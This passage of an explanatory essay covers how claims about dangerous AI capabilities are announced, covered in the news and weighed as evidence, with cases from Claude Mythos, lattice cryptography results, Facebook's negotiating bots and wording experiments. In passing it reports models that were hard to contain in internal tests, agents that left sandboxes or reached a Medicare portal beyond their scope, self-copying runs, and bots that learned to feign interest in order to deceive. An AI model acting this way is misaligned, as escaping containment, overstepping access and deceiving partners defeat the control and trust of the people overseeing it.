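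Both critics also cited evidence from the security company AISLE that small, freely available models could find the same flaws. AISLE had shown the models the faulty section of code, often with a hint. A system searching on its own would have to find that section among huge amounts of other code. AISLE itself called its results an upper bound. A reader pointed out in a comment on Newport's article that two of the findings it listed, one from the head of Hugging Face and one from a researcher at AISLE, came from the same experiment.

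Others thought the restriction made sense. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, accepted Anthropic's case for giving the software industry time to prepare. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compared the decision with OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2. OpenAI had acted as a general precaution, not knowing what GPT-2 might do, whereas Anthropic could point to specific flaws in particular programs. This difference is a good reply to people who cite GPT-2 as if every withheld release were the same.

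The word "marketing" covers at least two accusations, that the company doesn't believe its own warning and that the warning is exaggerated. Either can be true without the other. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in seeming to have the most powerful model, but it would have had the same interest if everything it wrote was accurate. The system card also contains material that a pure advertisement would leave out. For example, staff had credited the model with several major research contributions in its first weeks, but when Anthropic looked into them, they turned out to be smaller or different from what people had first thought. Such admissions make the document more useful, but they don't prove much about motive, because looking honest could also be good marketing.

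### How much an announcement should count

The rule for updating on evidence applies to announcements as it does to films. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a model has some dangerous capability. Suppose also that the company would announce the capability 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it weren't, perhaps because its researchers had misread a test or its managers wanted attention. The announcement is then three times as likely if the capability is real, so the odds rise to 3 to 4, a chance of about 43%.

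An outside group now tests the model and gets a result that is eight times as likely if the capability is real as if it is not. This multiplies the odds by 8, to 24 to 4, which puts the chance that the capability is real at about 86%. The outside test changes the odds more than the announcement did, as one would expect, because the testers have less to gain from the result.

Newport recommends that people "almost entirely discount" companies' claims until someone has checked them. In this example, that means treating the announcement as equally likely whether or not the capability is real, so the chance stays at 20%. The same outside test would then raise it to 67%, so even a reader who ignores the company completely should think the capability is more likely real than not. To treat the announcement as evidence against the capability, a reader would have to believe that companies are more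 likely to announce such capabilities when they aren't real.

After a few overblown warnings, a reader may decide that a company would make the announcement 60% of the time even without the capability. The announcement then raises the chance that the capability is real only from 20% to 27%. If a system with the capability would pass an outside test 80% of the time, and a system without it 10% of the time, a failed test would lower the chance from 43% to 14%.

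Ten articles about the same system card should count as one piece of evidence, as should films that borrow their plots from each other. The same goes for AISLE's experiment, however many people cite it. Readers also need to keep track of which claim the evidence supports. AISI's results strongly support the claim that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks. They give much weaker support to Friedman's fear that any criminal could use it to hack any major infrastructure, because AISI did not test a defended system.

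### An announcement with outside reviewers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results on lattice cryptography that unreleased Claude models had found. Lattice cryptography is meant to withstand quantum computers, and two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on it. The most prominent result was a new quantum attack on some of the underlying problems. A headline such as "AI finds attack on quantum-proof encryption" would resemble the plot of a thriller, but an outside assessment was available the same day.

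Anthropic had shown its results two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside experts. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the group wrote that the new attack would need vastly more computation to break the two standards than previously known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards.

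An attack that is worse in practice can still be a mathematical advance because it scales better. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 10^300 × n² steps. The number of steps grows much more slowly for the new attack, but the old one takes fewer steps until n passes 1,000. The two standards keep the size corresponding to n at 256 and add security in another way. CIRG still expects researchers to improve the attack soon. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support.

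The coverage could start from this assessment. Otto (2026) ran under the headline *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention, not a reason to worry*. On 3 December NIST (2026), the US agency responsible for the standards, published its own statement on what recent research meant for cryptographic security. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) thought the result had still received too much attention. He even found it reassuring, because if laboratories were looking for weaknesses in these standards and this was the best they had found, the standards were probably in good shape. To judge that, outsiders would also need to know about the failed attempts, and CIRG asked laboratories to report what they had tried, which systems had withstood the attempts, and how much effort they had made.

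Anthropic could not have announced Mythos Preview in quite the same way. Anyone can check a proof without the model that found it, but publishing details of unfixed software flaws would help attackers. Anthropic could still have given a named outside group earlier access to the model and published that group's assessment alongside its own, including what the tests did not cover.

A second cryptography story from the same week shows how little readers can learn from an announcement without such details. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not explain the discoveries. Valsorda had to infer from the accompanying advice that a widely used type of encryption, based on 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably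 broken or much weaker than people had thought. These discoveries are separate from the lattice results, but readers who saw only the headlines could easily confuse the two.

### What employees say in private

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that employees were more worried in private than their companies were in public. One would not expect this if warnings were only for publicity. More than two dozen sources told Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

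This is good evidence against the first version of the marketing charge, that nobody inside believes the warnings. The sources were anonymous, so they gained no publicity, and some accused their executives of being out of touch with the risks. A company is unlikely to plan a campaign in which its staff say they fear it will put profit before safety. The evidence isn't conclusive, because employees of AI companies often own shares, which may rise in value if people think the company's technology is frighteningly powerful.

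The report is much weaker evidence that the models are as dangerous as the employees fear. It does not say what the models were told to do in the tests, which safeguards were on, or how often containment failed. Two dozen colleagues who have seen the same internal results and discussed them with each other are not independent witnesses. Worried people also have more reason to talk to a reporter.

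In response, OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is an important qualification to any announcement of a withheld release, because the company's own staff may still be using the model every day. Anthropic's employees had been working with Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and the early version that emailed the researcher was already in use inside the company.

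## How news coverage changes a technical claim

Most people learn about a laboratory's result from a journalist, who has a few hundred words for the article and about ten for the headline. Shortening a technical claim can distort it, because most of its meaning usually depends on a few words, which are often the dullest.

A hypothetical paper might report, "Told to fetch a file, and with one permission check switched off, the agent left its folder in 2 of 50 runs." A reporter short of space could cut the opening and write that the agent left its folder in 2 of 50 runs. That is still true, but the agent now seems to have acted unprompted and against working safeguards. An editor might replace "left" with the more vivid "broke out of", which suggests a barrier and a wish to be free. With no room for the numbers, the headline might become "AI agents break out of their folders". The present tense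 makes this sound habitual, and the headline omits the 48 runs in which the agent stayed in its folder. Since there are no photographs of an agent leaving a folder, the publication might illustrate the story with a metal robot with red eyes.

Nobody in this example set out to deceive. A reader who sees only the final version may believe far more than the original sentence supports, and one who later finds that sentence may decide that the whole story was made up.

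### The chatbots that Facebook "shut down"

The best-known real case involves *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which described programs that Facebook's AI researchers had trained to bargain. Two programs saw the same five to seven books, hats and balls and had to agree in written English on who got what. Each had its own values for the items, hidden from the other and adding up to ten points. If their versions of the deal conflicted, both scored zero. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One then practised against another and adjusted itself to win more points.

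The points depended only on the deal, so nothing rewarded the programs for keeping to English. When the researchers let both programs adjust themselves, the messages drifted into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The paper mentions this problem only in passing. The researchers solved it by letting only one program learn and keeping the other fixed. After every four rounds of practice, they also trained the learning program on the human negotiations again.

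The fact-checking site Snopes traced what happened next. In mid-July, the magazine *Fast Co. Design* published a calm account in which the researcher Dhruv Batra said that repeating a word five times might simply mean wanting five of something. The next day, the businessman Elon Musk told American state governors that AI threatened human civilisation. By the end of the month, the chatbots were an international story. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, lists the *International Business Times* headline "Did we humans just create Frankenstein?" The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected others, including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI" and "Stopping a Skynet scenario before it begins". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reports that an Australian television channel called the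 episode an "artificial intelligence emergency".

Mike Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. The team had stopped some experiments and changed what the programs were rewarded for. Lewis said that by the headlines' standard, researchers shut down AI every time they stop a job on a computer. The June paper had already included the fix, about six weeks before the headlines appeared.

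Some of the coverage was close to literally true. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) opened by reporting that Facebook had abandoned an experiment, which is roughly what Lewis said. But the word "after" in the headline makes a change of settings look like a response to danger. Leaving out that nobody rewarded the programs for using English misled readers even more, because without that fact a story about a badly chosen target becomes one about machines that want privacy. Coverage that described "panic" also invented a motive for the engineers.

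The reporters also got the frequency wrong but, unlike in the invented example, they understated it. Programs that learn by communicating with each other often drift away from ordinary language. Ryan Lowe, then a research intern at OpenAI, told The Register that this was a "very general phenomenon" and nothing to worry about. The headlines presented this routine nuisance as a unique event, which made it seem more ominous.

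Some of the corrections also went too far. The Register called the programs "dumb bots" and wrote that they were hardly speaking a language, but Lewis told Snopes that in some sense they did have a simple one. eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* was sober, but said that perhaps the most important finding was that people couldn't tell they were negotiating with a machine. It left out that Lewis and colleagues had told these people they were dealing with other humans, and had reported only that few of them seemed to realise otherwise.

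The viral headlines were about the gibberish, but the paper also contains a finding that sounds more troubling than a private language. The programs sometimes feigned interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could give it up later as a concession. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive". The researchers chose this human verb themselves, and it described something useful to know about programs that learn from rewards.

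Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible", Business Standard reported, and several outlets published corrections within days. But four years later, Sorokopud (2021), in *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic*, found recent social media posts that repeated the original version and had hundreds of interactions. Many included pictures of frightening robots.

### What researchers have counted in the news

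People remember the chatbot story because it was extreme, so it is a poor guide to ordinary coverage. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched the more than three million articles the *New York Times* published in the 30 years from January 1986 and found about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to rate each paragraph for optimism and for particular hopes and fears.

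Fast and Horvitz found that optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period they studied. Coverage rose steeply from late 2009, with more articles of both kinds. One fear they tracked was that people would lose control of powerful AI, with Skynet as an example. The share of AI articles expressing this fear more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, but it was still rare, with 231 mentions in the whole period. That count may be too high, because a paragraph was included even if only one of its three raters saw the fear in it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another topic, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

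At least one major newspaper's coverage of AI was therefore not mainly alarming during those decades. But the study measured tone, and an optimistic article can be as inaccurate as a gloomy one. Journalists also may not have caused the growth in stories about loss of control. Researchers were themselves discussing the subject more, and a front-page story about one of their meetings appeared in 2009, just before the coverage rose sharply.

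Tone also says little about verbs. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, devised a way to measure how human a sentence makes a machine sound. They blank out the machine's name and have a language model estimate which pronoun would fill the gap. The score for the sentence is

A = ln [P(pronoun for a person) / P(pronoun for a thing)]

A score of 0 means that "he" or "she" is as likely as "it", and a score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. Most technical writing scores far below zero. The average in a random sample of sentences was −3.28, meaning "it" was about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun. Much of the difference comes from verbs. "The model struggles with" a task makes the model sound more human than "the model's performance is poor", although both report the same result.

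Cheng and colleagues scored about 600,000 research abstracts, and the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cited such papers, for how human they made machines sound. The news texts scored higher in each of the ten largest research fields. This was still true when they were compared only with the papers they cited. Typical verbs in the high-scoring news sentences were "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool".

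Over the 16 years of the study, anthropomorphic wording increased significantly in abstracts but not in headlines. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) extended the count with a simpler rule, under which an abstract qualifies if at least one sentence scores above zero. Over 40% of abstracts about large language models qualified in January 2023, and 48% did by December 2024. A reporter who copies a researcher's verbs therefore picks up more of this wording than before, so newsrooms are not responsible for all of it.

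A sentence can score high without being misleading. One of the high-scoring examples in the AnthroScore paper is a news sentence about how language models "don't actually think" and make things up. Another is about a system that has to "decide" whether to accept a computing job, which is a normal way to describe scheduling software. The comparison between headlines and abstracts also mixes a difference in accuracy with a difference in style, because headlines are short and favour active verbs whatever the subject.

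*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) is the broadest of these studies and the least numerical. It used software to group the words surrounding AI in 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to 2024 and 1.39 million Twitter posts, and it included 57 interviews with people who work in AI. One group of words from the newspapers joins "dystopian future" with "sci-fi", and one from Twitter joins "movie" with "Terminator" and "RoboCop". These appear in a long list alongside groups about joint replacement, customer service and robot vacuum cleaners. Science fiction is thus an established way of writing about AI, but only one of many.

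The interviews show that insiders shorten their claims too. One told relatives only that the job was selling data. Anthis and colleagues argue that this kind of loss can reverse the effect of a warning. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" is easily shortened to "superintelligence is coming", which is an advertisement to an investor. They point out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development to slow down, with a critical part in the decision to start the company. They did not measure whether wording like this changes what anyone does. But reports from laboratories are shortened in the same way, and tend to be repeated without the conditions of the test.

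### Pictures of the Terminator

Some of the strongest complaints about film imagery come from people who want the public to take the dangers of AI seriously. Emilia Javorsky directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on these dangers. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalled that when the institute began, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She was speaking from memory, but her account is consistent with Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, which described how news organisations ran alarming headlines about an even-handed letter the institute had published on AI safety research.

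The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* argues that a picture of an evil-looking robot with a gun illustrates the wrong worry. The picture combines three misconceptions, that the danger lies in machines becoming conscious, turning evil or having bodies. The institute worries about a very capable system whose goals differ from ours. Such a system would need only an internet connection to cause harm, and it could do so without hating people, just as people can destroy an anthill to build a dam without hating ants.

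This matters especially for containment claims, because the incidents that laboratories have reported involved passwords, network settings and software flaws. A reader who expects a metal skeleton has no way to connect that picture with a misconfigured network, and may reasonably conclude that nothing happened, since no such robots exist. The same picture could make some readers too frightened and others too relaxed. The institute has reason to care about the relaxed readers, because people who laugh at the Terminator won't support its campaigns.

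### An experiment on human wording

All these complaints assume that wording and pictures change what readers believe. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption about wording in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They made two versions of published explanatory articles that were neither for nor against AI. For example, one version states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other replaces this with "the mechanisms behind them". Half of the articles were about language models and half about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy.

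The researchers recruited 900 people in the United States between January and May 2026. Each answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages, and answered questions again. After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, 815 remained. For each question, the researchers calculated

effect = (change among readers of the human wording) − (change among readers of the plain wording)

Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as having just read several pages about AI.

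Failing to find an effect with an ordinary significance test doesn't show that there is none, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors. These work like the likelihood ratios in the earlier examples about films and announcements. For instance, a factor of 4 in favour of no effect would lower a 50% chance of an effect to 20%.

When the researchers combined the data for both kinds of technology, the results favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The result for the thirteenth, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The human wording also did not clearly lead people to use more of it themselves when they described a chatbot conversation.

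The results are less clear for language models alone, which are the systems that containment claims are about. The evidence favoured no effect on seven measures, weakly supported an effect on one (teachers again), and was inconclusive on five. One inconclusive measure was fear of losing control, which included statements such as the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn off a sufficiently advanced AI. With about 170 readers for each version, the experiment could not determine whether calling a model's workings "thinking" makes that fear stronger. For recommendation systems, the evidence on the same measure favoured no effect.

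A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. This tested whether a single reading session could change opinions at all. Afterwards, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37).

The second of these results is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared people in this group only with their own earlier answers, but asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading. If the later questions invited more doubt, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. The main comparison between wordings doesn't have this problem, because both groups answered the same two sets of questions.

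The result on losing control was inconclusive even for the alarming articles, which is a reason not to read much into the inconclusive result for human wording. The questions may have been too noisy to detect a change, or people may have firm views about whether anyone can switch off an AI. Seven pages of explanation also add little to years of hearing that computers think, learn and remember. Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure could have effects that a single session does not.

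### Experiments that changed the message

Other experiments found larger effects, but they changed more than the wording. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues made three short videos with the same narrator and nearly the same introduction. One presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text, one presented them as tools and focused on their uses, and one presented them as possible companions. In November 2024, 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI watched one of these videos or none, then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

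People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else. The other two videos did not change these ratings but did affect other measures, such as trust. A second study of 604 people, nine months later, found the same effect for the companion video. In that study, people who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on a language model's self-contradictory answers. This is one of the few results in this field that measure behavior rather than stated opinions.

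These findings don't contradict those of Hou and colleagues. A video about companions makes a claim about what language models are, and the survey then asked about that claim, so some viewers may have repeated what they had just heard. In Hou and colleagues' wording experiment, both versions made the same claims, and most of the questions were about less directly related topics, such as jobs and responsibility. A reader could decide that a chatbot has intentions without changing their opinion about whether it will replace doctors. The experiment also didn't ask about mental capacities, so the human wording might have changed beliefs about them without the survey detecting it.

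Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found a similar pattern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, where what people read changed their concern about its subject but not about a related one. Narratives about existential risks, which are risks that threaten humanity's survival, made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. Critics often complain that talk about existential risk draws attention away from present problems such as bias and misinformation.

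The experiments suggest that readers respond more to what an article tells them than to its choice of verbs. But a verb can be part of what an article tells them, so news coverage can still mislead through its wording. "Struggles with" differs from "performs poorly on" only in tone, whereas "escaped" implies a barrier that "reached the internet" does not, and there was no barrier in Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests. Similarly, "engineers panic" reports a different fact from "researchers change a setting". Hou and colleagues deliberately kept the facts the same in both versions, so their result covers only differences in tone.

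None of these experiments varied whether an article reports the conditions of a test, although for claims about capability and containment, leaving those out is the omission that matters most. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. All participants would read about the same incident, but only half would learn that the testers had told the model to leave its sandbox and had switched off a safeguard. Within each group, half would read that the model "left" and half that it "escaped", so the researchers could compare the effect of the wording with the effect of the missing conditions. They could also ask a question with a right answer, such as whether the incident shows that the model leaves sandboxes unprompted. Most studies of AI news measure whether people become more worried, which can't show whether they have become better informed.

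### Removing the human words

Several researchers want to change the vocabulary used to describe AI. Hou and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Inie, Zukerman and Bender among the proposals for finding and removing anthropomorphic wording. Cheng and colleagues recommend that authors choose their verbs carefully, and that a major language technology conference ask its reviewers to consider such wording or its authors to disclose how they addressed it.

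In the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker who means something by it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that once people think of a program as a speaker, they expect of it everything they expect of a person. They recommend describing the particular capacities that a system has demonstrated. Plain wording is also often more informative. "The program asked for an item that was worth nothing to it and later gave it up in exchange for another" is longer than "the program deceived its partner", but it lets readers judge whether "deceived" is the right word.

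The experiments give little reason to expect that rewording alone would change the public's opinions about AI. An earlier experiment by Inie and others (2024) also found that describing an AI system in human terms did not affect people's trust in it. A misleading word is still worth replacing, because some readers may base decisions on it even if most ignore it. Small effects could also matter if millions of people read the same words every day.

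A stronger objection is that some words normally used for people convey useful information about machines. The Future of Life Institute points out that a heat-seeking missile's flight is most simply explained by saying its goal is to hit a target, and that someone being chased by one would not be reassured to hear that machines can't have goals. Claims about propensity are hard to make without such words. Without "tried", writers would have trouble distinguishing an agent that made 40 different attempts to get past a login from one that happened to find it open. Anthis and colleagues doubt that anyone can completely stop people from seeing machines as human, and think it may be more realistic to steer people towards comparisons that fit what the systems can do.

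Mechanical wording doesn't guarantee an accurate report either. "AI software copied a model to another computer in 81% of runs" avoids human terms, and the figure, from Palisade Research's experiments, is accurate. But the sentence omits that the software was told to copy the model, that the targets were easy, and that refusals were excluded. "Told to escape, AI agent escapes" uses human terms, but it mentions the instruction, which is the fact that most changes the meaning of the result.

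If an editor has time for only one change, the evidence favours restoring an omitted condition over replacing a verb. The condition usually fits. For example, the invented result from the start of this section takes only twelve words to report with its condition: "AI agent left its folder in 2 of 50 tests, safeguard off".

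## Dismissing a claim as science fiction

A headline about an AI agent leaving its sandbox can also put readers off. Some of them recognise the plot, remember that somebody made it up, and stop reading. They rarely spell out their reasoning, but it seems to be this:

1. Films show machines escaping from the people who built them.
2. Screenwriters invented those events.
3. So a report of a machine escaping from the people who built it isn't serious.

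The first two statements are true, but the third follows only if nothing a writer invents can also happen. Benford published his story about a self-copying program 18 years before the Morris worm. Most events in science fiction never happen, so it is reasonable to doubt a film plot picked at random. The relevant number for a laboratory's report is how often such reports turn out to be wrong, which readers can't learn from films.

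### Why vivid claims need more checking

Resemblance to a story does give readers one reason for caution. People usually want less evidence before repeating a vivid claim than a dull one. Suppose researchers make 100 dull claims and 100 vivid ones, and half of each are correct. Journalists report 20 of the correct dull claims and 4 of the wrong ones, but 45 of the correct vivid claims and 30 of the wrong ones. Then 83% of the reported dull claims are correct but only 60% of the reported vivid ones, although the researchers were equally accurate about both.

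With these invented numbers, a vivid claim is still more likely to be right than wrong, so they justify checking it more carefully but not disbelieving it. The discount matters most to someone who has seen only the headline, because a reader who knows how the testers ran the test and what outsiders thought of it has better evidence than how exciting the claim sounds.

Strict standards of evidence can exclude useful information, though. In *Science and speculation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compares science to a court, which throws out rumours about a defendant even when they are informative. She is very concerned about the risks of AI, but she defends such rules because they let people who start from different assumptions agree on some facts. The process is slow, however. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists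 reached anything like a consensus. Global warming was still unproven in 1930, and anyone who dismissed it as false for that reason would have been mistaken.

### The "sci-fi alibi"

Kitzinger (2010), in *Questioning the sci-fi alibi*, argued that scientists and policymakers use fiction to explain away public concern about new technology. She interviewed members of both groups and studied official documents and news reports to see how they blamed films and novels for public resistance. She then reviewed research on fiction's effects on audiences and found no strong evidence for many of their claims. In her view, they often use the alibi to dismiss concerns as irrational and emotional, and it reinforces the assumption that only scientists see the future correctly. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of research published up to 2025, concludes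 that fiction's influence is complex and depends heavily on context.

For *Science fiction fears?* (2008), Hughes and Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales about nanotechnology, stem cell research and genetically modified (GM) crops. Nanotechnology, which people knew mainly from fiction, reminded them of *Star Trek* and worried them least, the opposite of what we would expect if fiction caused their fears. GM crops worried them most, but when asked for stories about modified plants, people struggled to think of any, and some suggested "Jack and the Beanstalk". They objected to GM crops because of the power of large companies, the lack of public consultation, and the government's record on earlier food scares such as mad cow disease.

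The comparison covers only three technologies, so the two rankings would be exact opposites one time in six by chance. Many participants also had little idea what nanotechnology was, which may be why it didn't worry them.

The conversations are more persuasive than the rankings. The only group with strong reservations about nanotechnology, a Muslim women's discussion group, began by talking about fictional machines that identify people on sight, then moved on to the suspicion Muslims had faced since the attacks of 11 September 2001. An official who heard only the film references would have missed a serious worry about surveillance. Only one of the 20 groups confused fact and fiction in the way scientists complain about, and its members asked for scientists to educate them. Several participants made the opposite mistake, assuming that creating an embryo without sperm, by a kind of electrical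 stimulation, was fantasy when it was real.

References to fiction can make a fear easier to dismiss. Hughes, Kitzinger and Murdock (2008), in *Media Discourses and Framing of Risk*, collected 641 British newspaper items from the first half of 2004 and found that journalists often mentioned science fiction to mock people's fears. One headline in *The Times* read "Grey-goo fears 'just fiction'", referring to the idea of tiny machines that copy themselves out of control. A woman in one focus group said the phrase "Franken foods" always made her laugh because she thought of monster carrots chasing people down the street. Mulkay, in *Frankenstein and the Debate Over Embryo Research*, had already shown that people in Britain's 1980s debate could use negative images from science fiction to support their arguments.

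### When developers give the warnings

Unlike the scientists in Kitzinger's study, who wanted the public to worry less about their work, many of the people building AI want the public to worry more. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, he wrote that his colleagues in the industry believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10%.

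In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he goes further and calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else, with help from a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines. He also complains that interviewers assume the people who make AI know best.

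Kitzinger's argument partly supports Ball, since she also objected to treating technical experts as the only people who can see the future. But tracing a warning to old stories doesn't refute it, just as mentioning Frankenstein didn't answer people who disliked Monsanto. Ball's examples also fit poorly with the idea that the industry imposed the story. They include Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Bostrom is a philosopher, and Yudkowsky and Soares work at a research institute that wants companies to stop developing superintelligence.

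### Distraction and responsibility

Other critics are less concerned with where the story came from than with the problems it draws attention away from. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, accepts that AI's problems are multiplying but says that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) adds that overstating what AI can do is itself harmful, because it leads armies and hospitals to use AI before it is ready, and staff who don't know the technology accept its mistakes.

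The critics also worry that talk of rogue machines distracts from human responsibility. If an agent "went rogue", a phrase whose use for OpenAI's models is still disputed, readers may forget to ask who gave it network access and who was supposed to be watching it. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, discusses an OpenAI agent that got into a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Korman considers this a mundane danger and thinks the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse.

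In the misconfigured hacking tests at Anthropic, people left the internet connection open, and they are responsible for that however the models' behaviour is described. But assigning responsibility also requires knowing what the agent did. A company that fails to close a connection makes a different mistake from one whose agent breaks through a barrier that everyone had reason to trust.

The objection that a report distracts from current harms is about attention, so it is not evidence that the report is false. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risks did not make people less concerned about current harms, although they did not study how legislators or editors spend their time. The two subjects also overlap, as in the Medicare case, where an agent entering a health insurance portal is a present harm that could also be described as a scene from a thriller.

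Critics of this dismissal think "science fiction" has become an excuse for not examining a claim. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, says that a 91-page report on the Hugging Face intrusion "reads like science fiction", but he correctly treats it as a record of events that investigators reconstructed from the agents' own messages. His headline also oversimplifies, however, because "AI risk deniers" groups everyone who doubts a catastrophe with people who refuse to read the report.

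Some people doubt claims about AI because the claims seem untestable, not because they resemble films. In *Fear Is Not an Argument*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2026) calls the claim that AI might soon kill everyone "vague and unfalsifiable", and brings up the fear of the Year 2000 bug. His complaint is fair for a prediction with no date or mechanism, but it doesn't apply to the count of runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of AISI's exercise, because anyone with the logs could check that count.

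In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) accepts that AI has real dangers but calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". His later essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that the blogger Scott Alexander helped to write. In that ending, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker has good reason to doubt this as a forecast, since every added detail makes a scenario less likely. But a report that a model got out of its sandbox doesn't depend on the drones, so a reader can reject them and still take the report seriously.

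The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi makes a more general objection. She calls it "purely speculative" that machines will soon build machines smarter than people, because nobody can say which steps they would take, and anybody who could would have done it already. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that the same argument would have ruled out expecting any invention, since nobody could have described how to build a wheel, for example, before more or less inventing it. Hattiangadi is still right that a date such as 2030 needs its own evidence.

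### The forecasting record

If far-fetched claims about AI usually turned out to be false, dismissing them would be a sensible habit even if the reasoning behind it were bad. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) uses Pinker's own record to argue the opposite. In 2022 Pinker guessed, and Alexander disagreed, that larger models would keep failing at sums such as adding one trophy to two. GPT-4 then did such sums easily. But mistakes made by one doubter and selected by his opponent are weak evidence about doubters in general.

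Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. In one of his own forecasts, Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

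Forecasts were furthest off in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, was about 2054. In September 2026, an OpenAI model seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted such progress. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

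In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a difficult programming test by the end of 2030. A model reached that score on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026.

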